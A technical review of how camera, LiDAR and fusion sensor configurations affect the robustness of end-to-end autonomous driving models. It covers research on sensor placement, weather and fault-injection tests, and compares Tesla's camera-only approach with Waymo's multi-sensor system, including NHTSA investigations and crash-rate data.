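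The four layouts appear to move the cameras and the LiDAR together. If so, the results cannot show which sensor's move reduced performance more. If the software is given the LiDAR's new position, moving the cameras should do more harm, because TransFuser places only its LiDAR data in a top-down grid. Testing this would take two more runs, one with only the cameras moved and one with only the LiDAR moved.

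LiDAR-only models can also be very sensitive to sensor position. In Estonia, the distance driven per intervention fell to roughly a tenth when the LiDAR was accidentally moved. However, those models took LiDAR images as input rather than a top-down grid.

### Moving only the cameras

In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested camera-based planners on nuScenes scenes as if the cameras had been tilted, raised, lowered or moved along the car. nuScenes contains no such views, so the researchers reconstructed each scene in 3D and rendered what a moved camera would have recorded. This took over eight hours per scene.

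In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on World4Drive, another camera-based planner. They also built a version that receives features from DA3, a large pretrained model that estimates depth. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Camera position | SparseDrive | VAD | VR-Drive | World4Drive | World4Drive with DA3 |
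|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Tilted by +5° | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Tilted by −10° | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 m higher | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 m lower | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 m along the car | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 7.10 | 6.61 |

World4Drive had the lowest error of these models with the cameras in their original positions, but by far the highest after two of the changes. A model that scores well with the training cameras may therefore do poorly on a car whose cameras are mounted differently.

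VAD, which arranges its camera features in a top-down grid, kept almost the same path error in four of the five tests. This fits the expectation that top-down formats cope better with a moved sensor. However, its collision rate more than doubled, from 0.22% to 0.47%, when the cameras were a metre higher.

These results are open-loop, and a model can score well on open-loop tests without using images. AD-MLP, a network that receives the car's motion but no images, had an error of 0.29 metres in every row, lower than any other model in the table.

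Cho and colleagues therefore also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA. TCP, an older camera-based model, had a driving score of 92.7 with its camera in the original position, 88.5 with the camera a metre higher, and zero with it 0.7 metres lower. AD-MLP, which uses no camera, scored 13.6, higher than TCP with the lowered camera.

The closed-loop test is small, using only a fifth of the routes in CARLA's Town05 Short set. VR-Drive scored 98.4 with its cameras a metre too high and 84.0 with them in the right place. There is no obvious reason why misplaced cameras would improve driving, so differences of 10 or 15 points in this test are probably noise, but TCP's fall to zero is too large to be noise.

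### Training on imagined camera positions

VR-Drive owes its stable results to views from camera positions that no real car recorded. During training:

1. The network estimates how far away each pixel is and turns it into a small, soft-edged blob in space, with its own size, colour and opacity.
2. The software picks a random camera height, tilt and position along the car, and renders the blobs from there.
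3. The planner trains on either the original or the rendered images. The human driver's path stays the same, since moving a camera does not change where the car should go.
4. An extra training objective pulls the features from the rendered images towards those from the originals, so that rendering faults do less harm.

Cho and colleagues trained the model on random camera positions that covered the range they later tested. They also trained a version on a narrower range that excluded all the test positions. With moved cameras, this version's average error was 0.82 metres, compared with 0.68 for the full-range version and 0.91 for a version with none of these additions. Its collision rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.11% and 0.30% respectively. Training on small shifts therefore helps with larger ones, at least in this range.

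### Correct calibration can make things worse

Hashimoto and colleagues found out why moving the cameras along the car caused such large errors. Their model calculates a position in space for every pixel:

p = R(K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d

Here *u* and *v* are the pixel's place in the image, *D* is its estimated depth, *K* describes the lens, *R* is the camera's direction and *d* is its position on the car. The model receives *p* along with the image features.

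When the model received images from the moved cameras but the old, incorrect values of *R* and *d*, its error fell from 6.61 metres to 0.51 metres. Restoring the old values for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 metres.

The changed images had therefore done little harm. The correct camera positions caused the problem because they produced values of *p* that did not occur in training. With the old values, everything in the scene appeared about a metre from its true place, but the model still performed quite well.

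This complicates the advice to measure a sensor's new position and enter it into the software. Even correct coordinates can be unfamiliar input to a network trained on data from only one position. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest planning from a top-down grid or voxels, which separates the scene from the camera's position. They did not test this, but VAD's results make it plausible.

*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) tested object detection rather than driving, rendering identical CARLA scenes with 14 camera arrangements. The geometric difference between two arrangements correlated strongly with how much detection performance changed between them. A carmaker could use such a measure to judge which new car models need fresh data before anyone drives them, although the correlation may not hold for planners.

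### LiDARs with other beam patterns

Almost all the evidence on replacing one LiDAR with another comes from object recognition, so it is indirect. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe performance losses when a detector tuned to one LiDAR arrangement receives data from another, even in the same region.

*3DLabelProp* (2025), a paper on labelling LiDAR points by object type, argues that a change of sensor matters far more for LiDAR than for cameras. Cameras differ in focal length and exposure, but they all produce a full grid of colours. LiDARs differ in number of beams and how they scan. The paper shows the same moment recorded by a 64-beam spinning LiDAR and by a solid-state LiDAR, which scans without a rotating head, and the point patterns look quite different.

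It also points out that no two public LiDAR datasets use the same sensor. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another is therefore usually dealing with a new city and a new LiDAR at once, so a poor result may be weak evidence that the model handles new cities badly. Camera-based models have the same problem to a lesser degree.

It is unclear whether this applies to driving. A planner that needs only the rough position of the road edge may still work when missing LiDAR beams prevent a detector from outlining a cyclist accurately.

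### What weather, light and dirt do to each signal

Fog weakens both camera and LiDAR signals, but a LiDAR pulse crosses it twice. If fog removes light at a rate α per metre, it multiplies the contrast of an object at distance *d* by e^(−αd) in a camera image and the strength of the object's LiDAR return by e^(−2αd). The LiDAR return also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

If visibility is 50 metres, a dark object at that distance keeps 5% of its contrast, and α is about 0.06. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark that degrades camera and LiDAR data for driving models built on vision-language models, uses this value for its heaviest LiDAR fog. In this fog, an object 20 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast in the camera image, and its LiDAR return keeps 9% of its strength.

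By the same calculation, this fog would cut the OS1 LiDAR's range for dark surfaces from 45 metres to about 17. A return strong enough to register still gives an accurate distance, whereas a camera-based model has to work with an image that is grey throughout.

Fog also creates false LiDAR points. Droplets near the sensor scatter some of each pulse straight back, and this backscatter can be stronger than the return from a car further away. The sensor may then record a surface a few metres ahead where there is only mist. Snowflakes also create false points, but these are scattered and isolated. Spray from a lorry can be harder to deal with because it hangs behind the lorry in a compact cloud that may look like another vehicle.

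Falling rain weakens the laser and streaks the camera image, while drops on the camera's glass bend the light and blur whatever lies behind them. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, so a camera-based model could mistake reflections of lamps for lane paint. The wet surface also reflects laser pulses forwards instead of back to the LiDAR, so stretches of road are missing from the point cloud.

Glare mainly affects cameras. When a low sun drives pixels to their maximum value, they carry no information about what lies in that direction, and darkening the image afterwards does not recover it. Strong sunlight can also add noise and false points to LiDAR data, but it does not normally hide a whole area.

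Dirt on a camera leaves a visible dark or blurred patch, while dirt on a LiDAR's window can leave a wedge with no returns. The wedge is dangerous because open sky and distant ground also give no returns, so a network that has learned to treat missing points as free space could steer towards the blocked area.

### Artificial faults on a real street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) added artificial faults to live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove down a public street. They studied 72 faults, far more than any earlier road test in this field. The study does not compare a camera-based driving model with a LiDAR-based one, because the two systems in the car work in completely different ways.

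| | Camera system | LiDAR system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | End-to-end network | Modular pipeline |
| From data to steering | Image directly to steering command | Groups points into obstacles, plans a path round them, then follows it |
| Map | None | Detailed lane map |
| Test route | Route B, with two turns | Route C, which starts earlier and ends at the same place |
| Levels of each fault | Five | Three |

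The camera network is similar to the small NVIDIA design that the Estonian team used. The LiDAR system is a version of the open-source software Autoware and finds obstacles with a conventional clustering method. The car's modular system locates the car using satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres.

The street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. Route A covers all of it, and routes B and C are shorter sections. The researchers trained the camera network on the same street in another season, so their results concern faults on a familiar road. In the fault tests, the car drove at 20 km/h.

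The researchers started each fault at its highest level and reduced the level until the car completed the route. Faults that took too long to compute could not be used in the car. Two detailed snow simulations, for instance, needed 22 and 36 seconds per LiDAR scan, and the LiDAR produces five scans a second. For fog, rain and snow, they used a faster method that deletes points at random and adds a few false points near the car. It keeps a point at distance *d* with probability e^(−αd).

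On the road, 15 of 36 camera faults and 16 of 20 LiDAR faults made the car fail at one or more levels. The table shows the results for weather and light.

| Artificial effect | End-to-end camera system | Modular LiDAR system |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes or snowfall | Failed at 4 of 5 levels | Failed at 2 of 3 levels |
| Strong sun | Failed at 3 of 5 levels | Failed at 2 of 3 levels |
| Rain | Completed the highest level, with drops on the lens | Failed at all 3 levels |
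| Fog | Too slow to run in the car | Failed at all 3 levels |

These results don't show that cameras are more robust than LiDAR, because each level had only one run and the levels aren't matched across sensors. Level 3 of LiDAR rain may not be as heavy as level 5 of raindrops on a lens. The low-compute simulations of LiDAR fog and rain were also harsher than the detailed ones. With low-compute fog, the system detected 77% of the objects it had detected in clean data, compared with 88% and 95% for two detailed versions. The low-compute snow was milder, and the system kept 89% of its detections, compared with only 35% and 43% with the two slowest simulations.

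The systems also failed differently. The camera network sometimes swung the wheel so wildly at the start that the test could not begin, and at other times turned too much or too little in a bend. When the LiDAR system failed, it mostly hit parked cars. It could still locate the lane using its map and satellite positioning, so damaged LiDAR data mainly affected its ability to avoid obstacles. A LiDAR-only end-to-end model would have neither the map nor the positioning, and might well leave the road too.

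Lambertenghi and colleagues also simulated a LiDAR with fewer beams. The system kept 75% of its detections on average and crashed at the two higher levels. With one method of deleting points at random, it kept 74% and the car completed the highest level. Losing whole beams may be worse than losing scattered points, but chance could also explain the difference, because another random method kept 97% of detections and still led to two crashes.

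Tests on recorded data predicted these failures poorly. For the camera system, the change in steering on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, and the equivalent correlation for lost LiDAR detections was 0.40. None of the five worst camera faults on recordings was among the five worst on the road.

### Real mud, glare and raindrops

In the study's most useful experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues roughly doubled the camera network's training data by adding one artificially damaged copy of each image. They then had the old and new networks each drive the whole street three times in real conditions.

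| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Trained on damaged images, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The rise from 1 completed run in 12 to 12 in 12 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The artificial image damage helped even though it included crude, unrealistic effects such as zigzag lines and false colours. Much of the apparent weakness of cameras in bad conditions may therefore come from using small networks trained only on clean images.

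The original network had completed the test at the highest level of artificial raindrops but failed every run with real ones. The test with real raindrops used the longer route, which may have made it harder. Even so, passing a test with artificial rain seems to be weak evidence that a car can drive in real rain.

The experiment had no LiDAR equivalent because a clustering method has no network to retrain. A comparison would need a LiDAR-only driving model trained with and without artificial fog, spray and dirt. Both networks had also trained on the same street used in the test, so the improvement might be smaller on an unfamiliar road.

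### Damaged sensors in a fusion model

A fusion model could use its working sensor to make up for a damaged one, but only if the network learns when to rely less on a faulty input. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* on CARLA's Longest6 routes, each with a lasting fault in the camera, the LiDAR or both. The eight kinds of camera fault included mud, flare, darkness and motion blur. The five LiDAR faults included a blocked wedge of the field of view, missing distant points and false points like those from dust.

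They trained all the models with the same image and LiDAR networks. The table gives average driving scores over three runs.

| Model | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based | 18.4 ± 6.1 | – | – |
| LiDAR-only | – | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Fusion with fixed, equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
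| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

A second sensor makes a car more robust only if the network combines data from both sensors well. With a damaged camera, TransFuser scored 32.1 and the camera-based model 18.4, so the working LiDAR seems to have helped TransFuser. The equal-weight model also had a working LiDAR but scored only 14.7.

Tao and colleagues conclude that TransFuser depends more on its camera, because camera faults lowered its score more than LiDAR faults did. But the difference is 4.3 points, less than the variation between runs. The severity of the faults is also hard to compare, because nobody can say how much mud on a lens is equivalent to a blocked wedge of the LiDAR's view.

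A damaged LiDAR may cancel most of the benefit of having one. TransFuser's 36.4 is close to the 37.3 that Chitta and colleagues measured on the same routes for Latent TransFuser, which had working cameras and no LiDAR. The two studies trained their models separately, so the comparison is rough.

The new model, VG-SAF, estimates how unreliable each part of its input is:

1. During training, the software damages an image or LiDAR scan and records how badly it has damaged each part, on a scale *M* from 0 to 1.
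2. The network learns to raise its estimated variance *V* in the damaged parts. The target is V = V₀e^(αM), where V₀ is the variance for the clean input. With α = 3, a completely destroyed part should have about 20 times the clean variance.
3. Before combining the sensors, the network multiplies each part's features by e^(−ηV), where it learns the value of η. If η were 0.1, a part with a variance of 1 would keep 90% of its strength and one with a variance of 20 would keep 14%.
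4. A separate weight shifts trust from one sensor to the other when a sensor has few reliable parts left. It never falls below 0.15, so the model cannot ignore a sensor altogether.

When mud covers part of a camera's view, a model that works on small areas can reject the dirty patch and still use the clean part to detect a traffic light, which it would miss if it rejected the whole camera.

VG-SAF beat TransFuser by between 8.5 and 13.7 points. With only three runs per model, a single lead of this size would not be conclusive, but VG-SAF led in all three comparisons. The cause is less certain, because VG-SAF was trained on the same kinds of fault that appeared in the test, although on other routes. Part of its advantage may come from this training rather than from the way it weights its input. Testing a TransFuser trained on the same damaged data would show whether it does.

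Other recent benchmarks for end-to-end planners degrade only the camera images. *PriorEye* (2026) overlays pictures of real lens contamination on the images in navhard, the harder set of NAVSIM scenes. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) blurs, darkens and compresses NAVSIM images, and excludes some kinds of damage from training to test whether robustness carries over to them. Tao and colleagues' main test would have been stronger if it had also kept some kinds of damage out of training. Neither benchmark can show whether LiDAR would have helped.

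### Losing a sensor completely

A fusion model that loses a sensor can drive worse than a model that never had it. Suppose a simple model averages a camera-based steering estimate and a LiDAR-based one. In a bend that needs a curvature of 0.02 per metre, each sensor contributes 0.01. If the LiDAR fails and its estimate drops to zero, the car steers only half as much as it should and runs wide, even though the camera-based estimate is correct.

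Sensor dropout is the usual remedy. In some training steps, the software blanks out one or more sensors at random, so the network has to learn to drive with what remains. (The triggered LiDAR failures at MIT were a different problem, since that model had no second sensor and relied on predictions from a few metres back.)

Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026), in *MAMMOTH*, used sensor dropout for an off-road robot with a colour camera, a thermal camera, a LiDAR and a measurement of its own speed. They then switched sensors off in forest-like terrain, by day and at night. The table gives collisions per minute.

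| Working sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All except the colour camera | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| All except the thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All except LiDAR | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Colour camera and LiDAR | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Colour camera alone | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The robot kept working with any one sensor missing. Without LiDAR, daytime collisions rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per minute, but each test lasted only 12 minutes, so this is a rise from about 8 collisions to 14, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). Adding LiDAR when the robot had only the colour camera made a bigger difference, cutting the total over both tests from about 38 collisions to 17, which would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

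Kotian and colleagues present the results as evidence that sensor dropout works, but they did not train a version without it, so the study cannot show how much dropout contributed. The robot also moved at 0.8 metres per second, slower than walking pace, and met no traffic.

The flexibility may make the model worse at driving with a single sensor. With only its colour camera, their model had 1.5 collisions per minute by day, while NoMaD, a model designed for a colour camera, had 1.3. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is no evidence that learning with four sensors makes a model better at driving with one. A car could instead carry a separately trained camera-based model and switch to it when the LiDAR stops. Mud or fog would be harder to handle this way, because the LiDAR still delivers data.

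Object detection offers more indirect evidence on missing sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with sensor dropout that kept 85% of its average precision without cameras but only 67% without LiDAR. *UniBEV*, by Wang, Caesar and colleagues, presents a detector that runs on both sensors or on either one without retraining. *ModalPatch* (2026) tests shorter interruptions, in which each sensor's data is missing at random up to half the time. At that rate, both sensors are missing in a quarter of all frames, and the detector can use only information from earlier frames.

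*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites MultiCorrupt, a detection benchmark in which a model's robustness depended strongly on how it combined its sensors. Tao and colleagues found the same for driving.

The detection results do not show that a car can do without its cameras more easily than its LiDAR. The nuScenes detection benchmark scores models on how accurately they place boxes in three dimensions, which is LiDAR's main strength, and does not test whether they can read a traffic light. In Tao and colleagues' CARLA test, the LiDAR-only model often ran red lights even where it had enough information about the shape of the road.

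## Vehicles on public roads: Tesla without LiDAR and Waymo with it

The rivalry between Tesla and Waymo is the best-known test of the two approaches. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras with LiDAR and radar.

Waymo has by far the stronger record of driving without a person at the wheel. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine Tesla crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. This is useful evidence about the two companies' systems but weak evidence about LiDAR, because the systems differ in many other ways.

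### The two systems in late 2026

Tesla calls its driving software Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Private owners use FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires them to watch the road and step in when necessary. Tesla's robotaxis use an unsupervised version. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

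Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system has 17-megapixel cameras, fewer than half as many as the previous system, and built-in cleaning to keep them clear of rain, dirt and ice. *Waymo*, an unofficial technical summary by kvynlim, lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars.

Waymo operates without a driver on a much larger scale than Tesla. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets, which is about the size of Tesla's whole robotaxi area in Houston, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

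| | Tesla, private cars | Tesla, robotaxis | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for the surroundings | Cameras | Cameras | Cameras, LiDAR and radar |
| Who supervises | The owner | Nobody in the car, where the service is driverless | Nobody in the car |
| Where it drives | Wherever Tesla offers FSD | Limited areas, including parts of Austin and Houston | Limited, mapped areas |
| Driverless distance | None | About 380,000 miles, reported by August 2026 | Over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 |

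Tesla's system is more purely end-to-end than Waymo's. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end network. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular system was much easier to debug, but writing human values into code was very difficult.

Waymo rejects "pure" end-to-end driving, yet it trains much of its system as one network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the design:

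1. One network combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time. It outputs detected objects and learned features.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear.
3. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and propose paths.
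4. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Training can adjust the first three parts together, so they would count as an end-to-end fusion model under Guan and colleagues' broad definition. This large model is too slow for a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one with the same structure to imitate it.

The companies also enter cities differently. Waymo uses detailed maps to speed up its safety checks, so that even the first public rides can be driverless, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla owners can use FSD wherever the company offers it, but Tesla's robotaxis start in a limited zone. In Austin, they began in June 2025 with safety riders in the front seat.

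Neither company's robotaxi launch in a new city is a zero-shot test. Waymo maps the streets beforehand, and Tesla's customers have probably recorded plenty of driving in any large American city before its robotaxis arrive.

### Tesla's case for cameras

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla reasons that if humans can drive with eyes and a brain, a car should manage with cameras and enough computing power. Signs, signals and lane markings are also made to be seen.

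The second argument concerns data. Tesla has claimed that its global fleet drives half a million miles, roughly a lifetime of driving, every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore handle even very rare situations. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA includes this among the statements it wants Tesla to justify. At the claimed rate, about 206 million miles a day, Tesla's fleet would need only about 32 hours to match the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. That is a large advantage if rare events are the main obstacle to driverless cars.

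Distance driven is a crude measure of training data, though, because most driving is uneventful. NHTSA has asked how many of the examples used to train FSD's visibility warnings contain fog, glare or airborne dust. More recordings also can't restore details that a camera missed because of glare.

Tesla's third argument is that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If LiDAR detects an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to decide which to trust. "This sensor ambiguity causes increased, not decreased, risk," Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote, in words quoted in Business Insider's *Rivian CEO*. He added that it was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. (Waymo later did offer freeway rides, though it paused them in November 2026.)

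The carmaker Rivian disagrees, arguing that modern networks can learn to combine different sensors and that LiDAR now costs a couple of hundred dollars instead of tens of thousands. The simulator tests with damaged sensors suggest that Musk has identified a real but avoidable problem, because the results depended heavily on how each model combined its sensors.

### Waymo's case for LiDAR and radar

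Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued the opposing case in a talk in August 2026. CarScoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports that he accepted cameras as a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or building a driver-assistance product. But he said that for a car that has to be far safer than a person, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early".

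Suppose, for example, that software mistakes cause 10 crashes per million miles and hazards the sensors can't detect cause 1. Cutting software mistakes by a factor of ten lowers the total from 11 to 2. Another tenfold cut lowers it to 1.1, and a third to 1.01, but better software alone can't bring it below 1.

The disagreement is about how high that floor is for cameras. Dolgov described a dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR detected a pedestrian when the cameras could see almost nothing. His example shows that such situations exist, but not how often they cause crashes.

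A camera-based car could also slow down or stop when its view is poor. Bad weather would then make the service less available, but not necessarily less safe. This depends on the car detecting when its view is poor, and NHTSA is investigating whether FSD does.

Dolgov also argued that a driverless car needs backup sensors in any case. He said they might as well work on different physical principles, so that one condition is less likely to disable all the sensors, according to excerpts in a forum post, *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*.

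Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo, in training its models, found visibility far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Waymo gave Axios no figures. Better visibility also doesn't necessarily mean better driving, and in the public benchmarks, adding LiDAR has sometimes barely changed how well a model drives. Axios also points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo.

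Sterling Anderson, who led Tesla's Autopilot project in 2015 and 2016 and is now General Motors' chief product officer, sided with Waymo against relying on cameras alone in an interview with The Verge on 27 October 2026. According to IT之家's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said the laws of physics make it certain that cameras alone will fail in some situations. He argued that radar is already cheap, so removing it is a strange article of faith. Radar can see through thick fog and measure another vehicle's speed instantly, which cameras can't do.

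Most of those points support radar rather than LiDAR. Anderson's main argument for LiDAR was that it works at wavelengths close to visible light, so engineers can train it jointly with cameras and improve the whole system faster. That is plausible, but it is also compatible with using LiDAR only on the cars that collect training data. GM plans to put cameras, radar and LiDAR on its 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, for a motorway system meant to keep driving even if the driver falls asleep.

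Musk has not always dismissed other sensors. In 2021 he said that high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but did not exist, according to IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026), which adds that several such radars are now on sale.

### EMMA, Waymo's camera-based research model

Waymo has also studied driving without LiDAR. Its research model EMMA, introduced in October 2024, is built on Gemini and turns camera images directly into planned paths, detected objects and road layouts. kvynlim's *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment* reports that EMMA was not in Waymo's production cars as of early 2026.

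Waymo reported that joint training helped EMMA with tasks such as detecting objects and mapping roads, and saw potential in it as a general driving model. But Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo also listed obstacles to using EMMA as a standalone driver: it takes a lot of computing power to run, can process only a few image frames and does not use LiDAR or radar.

EMMA's missing sensors are therefore one of several stated weaknesses. Measuring how much they matter would require comparing EMMA with an otherwise identical version that uses LiDAR. Waymo's current design still uses a camera-based, Gemini-trained model to interpret unusual scenes, but not for split-second control. The company says such models are too slow for that and lack spatial awareness on their own.

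### The investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It then moved the case to an Engineering Analysis, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The new stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

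The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and to warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on a better visibility warning in June 2024. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released this feature or which cars had it.

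In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. It asked how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update changed a warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether claims such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate.

One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) takes this as a sign that the investigation now targets Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA calls the document relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

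Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December.

These crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail dangerously in poor visibility. They aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far FSD drove in such conditions. They also don't show how many of the crashes LiDAR would have prevented, though it would probably have helped most in glare and less reliably in thick fog or dust.

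A request for Tesla's tests in poor visibility before and after it dropped radar in 2021 may produce the most informative answer. If the software was otherwise similar, those tests could come much closer to isolating the effect of one sensor than any comparison with Waymo, although that sensor would be radar rather than LiDAR.

Some of FSD's other alleged faults have little to do with LiDAR. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) concerns FSD's responses to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The agency is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles.

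### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The latest figures cover about 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below are approximate figures calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected for humans | Waymo |
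|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 80 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,025 | 185 |

The reduction in serious crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, if the human benchmark is right.

The benchmark is harder to check, but independent work also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo only opened to the public there in 2025, so that figure probably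 rests on relatively few miles.

Waymo's headline figures combine all kinds of weather, so they don't show how well its cars drive in fog or snow. The company also suspends service in some storms, when many people keep driving. Unless the benchmark corrects for these suspensions, the comparison with human drivers is somewhat too favourable to Waymo.

### Waymo in bad weather and new places

*Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) said that Waymo's cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that the company was still preparing them for snowier winters. In February 2026, Waymo said its newest system could expand into places with extreme winter weather, and that its LiDAR worked better in heavy road spray and its radar worked better in rain and snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, where winters are snowy. The company's own descriptions are much weaker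 evidence than separate crash rates for snow or fog would be.

Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 as a storm flooded streets, a day after California regulators barred its cars from freeways following several safety incidents (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Some of its cars stalled in the heavy rain that week. Waymo paused service again from 23 November, before more rain and exceptionally high tides (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

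LiDAR and radar therefore do not enable a car to drive in all weather. Flooding is particularly hard because neither sensor can easily measure the water's depth. Stopping the service may well have been the safe choice.

Waymo also paused all its US freeway driving that week because its cars struggled with construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Brad Anderson (2026) in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* The cars had every sensor Waymo considers necessary, so the problem may have been in interpreting the scene or deciding what to do. Roadworks also create what is in effect a new road, even in a familiar city, because the layout no longer matches the stored map.

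### Why fleet figures cannot settle the sensor question

Waymo's cars have radar as well as LiDAR, so even a matched comparison with Tesla couldn't separate the effects of the two sensors. Waymo says radar in particular can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. In the CARLA tests of TransFuser v6, adding radar helped about as much as adding LiDAR.

Maps also make the comparison harder. Waymo says its maps are especially helpful in poor visibility, because the car already has a record of the road layout. A camera-based car with the same map might also drive better in fog.

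The two companies also train their models differently. Waymo now has far more recordings of its cars driving themselves than of people driving them, and it also trains by trial and error in simulation. Tesla has a much larger and more varied fleet, but a person is responsible for nearly all of the fleet's driving. Both companies have remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, and crash rates do not measure how much that help contributes.

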